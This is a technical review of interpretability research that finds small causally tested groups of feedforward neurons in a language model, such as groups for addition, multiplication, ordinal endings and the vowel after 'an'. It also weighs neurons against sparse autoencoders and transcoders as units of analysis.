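The search used ten million text prompts, half from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from mathematical web pages. It also used almost 500,000 prompts, including code and quiz questions, aimed at behaviours that researchers already knew to depend on few neurons. Human expectations therefore still influenced the search somewhat, through the choice of text.

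At the last token of each prompt $x$, they took the model's most likely next token, $\hat{y}$, and gave every neuron $j$ the score

$$a_j = \left| m_j\, \frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y} \mid x)}{\partial m_j} \right| .$$

The derivative is the rate at which the log probability of $\hat{y}$ changes with the neuron's activation $m_j$. Multiplying it by $m_j$ estimates how much the log probability would change if the activation were zero. A neuron with an activation of 4 and a derivative of 0.05 scores 0.2, while one with an activation of −1 and a derivative of 0.6 scores 0.6.

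For each prompt, Shilov and colleagues kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, 150 in total. They linked two neurons if the pair shared at least five prompts and the number they shared was at least 8 standard deviations above what chance would predict. The number of standard deviations was also the strength of the link. For example, two neurons that each appear on 10,000 of the ten million prompts would share about 10 by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3.2, so sharing 100 would put them 28 standard deviations above chance. Raw counts would have favoured neurons that matter almost everywhere, since two neurons that each appear on a fifth of all prompts would share 400,000 by chance.

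A standard method called the Leiden algorithm then divides this network into groups. It looks for the division with the highest value of

$$\sum_C \left( W_C - \gamma\,\frac{n_C(n_C-1)}{2} \right),$$

where $W_C$ is the total strength of the links inside group $C$, $n_C$ is the number of neurons in it, and $\gamma$ is a constant. Every pair of neurons in a group costs $\gamma$, so a higher $\gamma$ gives smaller groups. Take three neurons with link strengths of 300, 300 and 100. At $\gamma = 128$, keeping them together scores 700 − 384 = 316, while keeping only a strongly linked pair scores 300 − 128 = 172. At $\gamma = 256$, the trio scores −68 and the pair 44, so one neuron splits off.

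No single value suits every behaviour, so the researchers used six, from 32 to 1,024, and pooled the results. They removed 17 "always on" neurons, which appeared on more than a fifth of the prompts, and discarded groups of more than 128 neurons.

### Three tests on new prompts

Neurons can be important on the same prompts without doing anything together, so Shilov and colleagues tested the groups on another ten million prompts. They compared the model's next-token probabilities before an intervention, $p$, with those after it, $q$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

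$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_w p(w) \log \frac{p(w)}{q(w)} .$$

The divergence is zero if nothing changes. If the model was certain of one token, a divergence of 0.2 means this token's probability fell to 82%, and 0.7 means it fell to 50%.

| Test | Neurons set to zero in the group's layers | Divergence required |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity of the group | The group | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency of the group | All except the group and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
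| Necessity of the layers | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

Testing whether the layers are necessary rules out trivial results. If the model can complete a phrase without layers 18 and 19, any eight neurons in those layers will appear sufficient because none of them are necessary.

The interventions affect only the last token, while attention and all the other layers run as usual. In "2 + 5 =", the search therefore misses a neuron that processes the 2 at the 2's position.

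A group also has several chances to pass on each prompt, because the researchers tested every run of consecutive entries in its list of layers, which makes 55 runs for a group spread over ten layers. To measure how often groups pass by chance, they swapped neurons between groups within each layer and repeated the tests. In a smaller experiment with one million prompts, the real groups passed on 9.94% of the test prompts and the shuffled groups on 2.91%. This is a demanding baseline, because the shuffled groups consist of neurons the method had already selected as influential.

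The same experiment compared ways of scoring neurons. When the researchers ranked neurons by the size of the activation alone, the groups passed for only 2.72% of the prompts. Multiplying the activation size by the length of the value vector, as Geva and colleagues had done, raised this to 2.74%. These results weaken the case for Rai and Yao's first step, which also ranks neurons by activation, because a neuron can be strongly active without having much to do with the next prediction.

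In the main experiment, at least one group passed all three tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts. On 8.7% of prompts, a single group passed in four or more layers, and on 3.3%, in twelve or more. Shilov and colleagues call these prompts "explained", meaning only that a small group of neurons accounts for what the feedforward part of those layers contributes. On the remaining prompts, the model may rely on larger sets of neurons, or the method may have missed the small ones.

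### The groups for numbers

The table shows four groups of neurons related to numbers or number words. The last two columns give the model's top prediction with and without each group.

| Group | Neurons | Layers | End of the prompt | With | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 8 | 18–19 | 43 active cases (40 at the border and | three | four |
| Multiplication | 42 | 18–21 | 799 = 17 x | 47 | 43 |
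| Ordinal endings | 21 | Nine layers from 1 to 27 | Last updated date: 22 | nd | th |
| "Fraction" | 2 | 29 | we could conceivably give | fractions (21%) | fractions (74%) |

The addition example is arguably a subtraction, since the model has to work out 43 − 40, though it can also be read as an addition with a missing number, 40 + ? = 43. Shilov and colleagues report that the group is necessary and sufficient on a range of addition prompts, and they describe no separate group for subtraction. This is only one prompt, but it supports the suspicion that "addition" is too narrow a name for the neurons that combine quantities in these layers.

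The multiplication group also covers tasks that schools teach separately as multiplication, factorisation, division and unit conversion. It is necessary for completing "2\*8=" and "799 = 17 x", the second of which requires dividing 799 by 17, and for converting 112 km into miles. All of these tasks involve two numbers and their product, and differ in which of the three is missing. The model may represent this relation instead of the separate operations.

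The errors suggest that the groups have a narrower role, which is to determine the exact answer, while the rest of the network supplies the right kind of answer and its approximate size. Without the multiplication group, the model answers 43, which is also a two-digit prime and close to 47. Without the addition group, it answers "four" instead of "three". The tests only measure whether a group preserves the model's own prediction, which can be wrong. For example, the model converts 112 km to 68 miles, although the right figure is about 69.6.

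The two groups don't show that addition and multiplication use different neurons, because the Leiden algorithm assigns every neuron to exactly one group at each value of $\gamma$. If a neuron in layer 18 helps with both operations, the algorithm still puts it in only one group, and the other group looks smaller and more separate than it is.

The ordinal group seems to supply the exceptions to "th" rather than ordinal endings in general. Without it, the model writes "22th" with a probability of 99%, so it still predicts an ordinal ending. Comparing 22 with 12 would show what the group responds to, because 12 also ends in 2 but takes the regular "th".

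The two neurons in layer 29 make "fraction" less likely. Removing them raises the probability of "fractions" after "we could conceivably give" from 21% to 74%, so they seem to suppress a word to which the rest of the model gives too high a probability. A word search could easily mislabel such neurons or miss them. If their activations are negative, "fraction" will be near the top of their vocabulary projections, and GPT-4 might well label them as promoting the concept. If their activations are positive, the word will be near the bottom and the search won't find them.

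Suppression like this is common. At one value of $\gamma$, 19.5% of the groups adjust the probability of a particular word largely regardless of context, often by lowering it.

### Checking the scores against 28 known neurons

Shilov and colleagues tested whether the scoring formula gives high scores to neurons already tied to arithmetic. They used the tasks from Feucht and colleagues, who had identified 28 addition neurons in layer 18 by a different method. For each task, Shilov and colleagues averaged each neuron's score over 256 prompts and took the top 40 of the layer's 14,336 neurons.

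| Task | Known neurons | In the top 40 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 28 | 17 | 60.7% |
| Hours | 26 | 20 | 76.9% |
| Months | 16 | 13 | 81.3% |
| Weekdays | 15 | 14 | 93.3% |

On average, 40 randomly chosen neurons would include fewer than one of the 28, so the formula works well. But the prompts were already sorted by task, so the check gives little evidence about whether the later steps can assemble the group from ordinary text. The main search also keeps only five neurons per layer on each prompt, so at most five of the 28 can appear together. This may be one reason its addition group has just eight neurons in two layers.

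### Connectives and percentages

Shilov and colleagues report no group for "therefore" or any other connective, or for percentages. This is weak evidence that no such groups exist, because the paper prints only 13 examples out of thousands. Its instructions for labelling groups mention the promotion of "next" in phrases about sequence, and the German "Deshalb" ("therefore") at the start of a translated sentence, so the researchers may have seen groups of this kind when they wrote them.

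The method is also poorly suited to connectives. It scores neurons by their effect on the most likely next token, and "therefore" will rarely be that token because a new sentence can usually begin in so many ways. Neurons for percentages should be easier to find, since "%" is often the obvious next token after a number.

The labels come from a predefined list. Shilov and colleagues wrote a taxonomy of behaviours and had a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, assign 5,281 groups to it. The model put 42.3% of them under common phrases, such as "each other", and only 3.7% under retrieval and computation, which covers factual recall and copying as well as arithmetic. The method therefore still uses human categories, but applies them after the groups have been found. They do less harm there than in Rai and Yao's search, because a group with a bad label has still passed the causal tests and can be relabelled.

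### Six neurons for the word after "an"

One group of six neurons, in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, makes the model choose words that begin with a vowel after "an". Removing them changes the model's top continuation of "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial".

Shilov and colleagues tested the group on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". They sampled these prompts without checking whether the group passed its tests on them. On average, the model gave its top token a probability of 0.57.

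| Neurons set to zero in the six layers | Median divergence | Average change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The six | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except the always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All except the six and the always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The six neurons can substitute for all 86,016 neurons in their layers. Disabling only these six does more damage than disabling nearly all the neurons, presumably because the other neurons then push the prediction towards different words. Disabling six random neurons usually had almost no effect.

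None of the six neurons is necessary by itself. The researchers tested every subset of the six on 100 prompts where the group had passed its tests. Each time, they kept only that subset and the always-on neurons active and set all other neurons in these layers to zero.

| Members of the group kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except L14N11888 and L5N3846 | 0.65 |
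| All except L14N11888, L5N3846 and L12N14182 | 2.20 |
| L14N11888 and L5N3846 only | 0.07 |
| L5N3846 and L12N14182 only | About 0.2 |
| L14N11888 only | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

L14N11888 is the strongest member, since it recovers most of the effect alone, but the others compensate almost perfectly when it is absent. Shilov and colleagues compare this to voting, where several unequal votes favour the same outcome, so losing one doesn't change the result.

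Disabling these six neurons one at a time would suggest that none of them matters. A single-neuron ablation with no effect is therefore poor evidence against a label, whether the neuron is labeled as arithmetic or grammatical. Ranking neurons within each layer, as Shilov and colleagues do, can still find redundant neurons because even a small effect may be among the largest in its layer, while a fixed threshold for single-neuron effects could miss all six.

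Other groups depend heavily on one member. In a group of seven neurons that copies names from earlier in the text, such as the file name "Delta.exe", removing L23N6134 alone raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. The researchers don't report a subset test for the addition or multiplication groups, so we don't know how much their members can replace one another.

### Neurons or learned features

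Shilov and colleagues build their groups from single neurons, which many researchers had come to regard as a poor starting point. In 2023, an Anthropic study in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers, argued that a model can represent more features than it has neurons as long as few are active at once. In this arrangement, called superposition, each feature is a direction across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many features. Cammarata recalls that the study's rater gave the median neuron of a small one-layer model 0 out of 14 for interpretability and the median learned feature 12. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders and to transcoders, which imitate a feedforward layer with a larger set of learned units.

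*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which a team at the research lab Transluce first released in November 2025, argues that earlier comparisons should have used a feedforward layer's hidden neurons. They had used the coordinates of the layer's output, as Stolfo and colleagues did. The team tested both on sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", where Llama 3.1 8B has to prefer "have" to "has". Circuits made of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than those made of output coordinates.

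A better scoring method closed most of the remaining gap to sparse autoencoders. It treats the attention weights, the normalisation and part of Swish as constants, so one backward pass is enough to compute the scores. A gated activation is then a product of two terms that both scale with the input, and multiplying the input by the gradient counts the activation twice. If the gate term is 3 and the up vector's term is 4, the activation is 12, but each term is credited with 12, for a total of 24. The method corrects this by halving the gradient at the product. About 200 neurons chosen by these scores preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and fixing them at their average activations removed nearly all of it.

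The team left 12 neurons out of its later circuits because they appeared in the results for every dataset. Three of the 12 are among the four always-on neurons in the layers of the "an" group, although Shilov and colleagues used different scores and prompts. Neurons like these could pass a careless test for almost any concept.

For arithmetic, neurons and learned features lead to similar findings. Anthropic researchers had found learned features for the final digit of a sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The Transluce team used 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99 to look for neurons with the same role. For each final digit, it found a neuron whose score could be used to distinguish a sum ending in that digit from one that didn't at least 90% of the time. These neurons were the best of many candidates. Because the team chose the digit categories in advance, this part of the work is again a search from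 a list of concepts.

Unlike learned features, neurons need no extra training and are exact parts of the model. Learned features reproduce the model's activations imperfectly, and a single concept can split into several of them. Tigges and colleagues add that most neurons' activations hardly matter at any given moment. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many "expert" subnetworks, they set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero. The model's prediction loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

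inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that this is one model and that the experiment left one always-active expert untouched. Counting that expert, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 models need per token to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell with size from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These figures can coexist with a circuit of 200 neurons, because the circuit only has to preserve a choice between two verbs, with the other neurons at their averages. But they suggest that a full account of even one ordinary prediction would involve far more neurons than anyone could read.

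Grouping and naming the parts of a circuit by hand is slow, whether the parts are neurons or transcoder features. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used GPT-5 mini to group and name the influential transcoder features of Gemma-2-2B. They tested 100 questions, such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas, and in 97 cases GPT-5 mini formed a group for the intermediate step, here "Texas". Switching these groups off made the right answer less likely, and doubling their activations made it more likely. The Transluce team found neurons for Texas in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and reducing their activations made the model name the capitals of other states. The team selected 23 of 257 influential neurons by hand, including the ones for Texas, and acknowledges that such circuits contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

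How well neurons work may depend on the purpose. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons can be used to steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, but they usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Naming arithmetic concepts is also difficult with learned features. When Patel and colleagues applied their procedure to arithmetic questions, the labels were too coarse to capture the structure that other researchers had already found.
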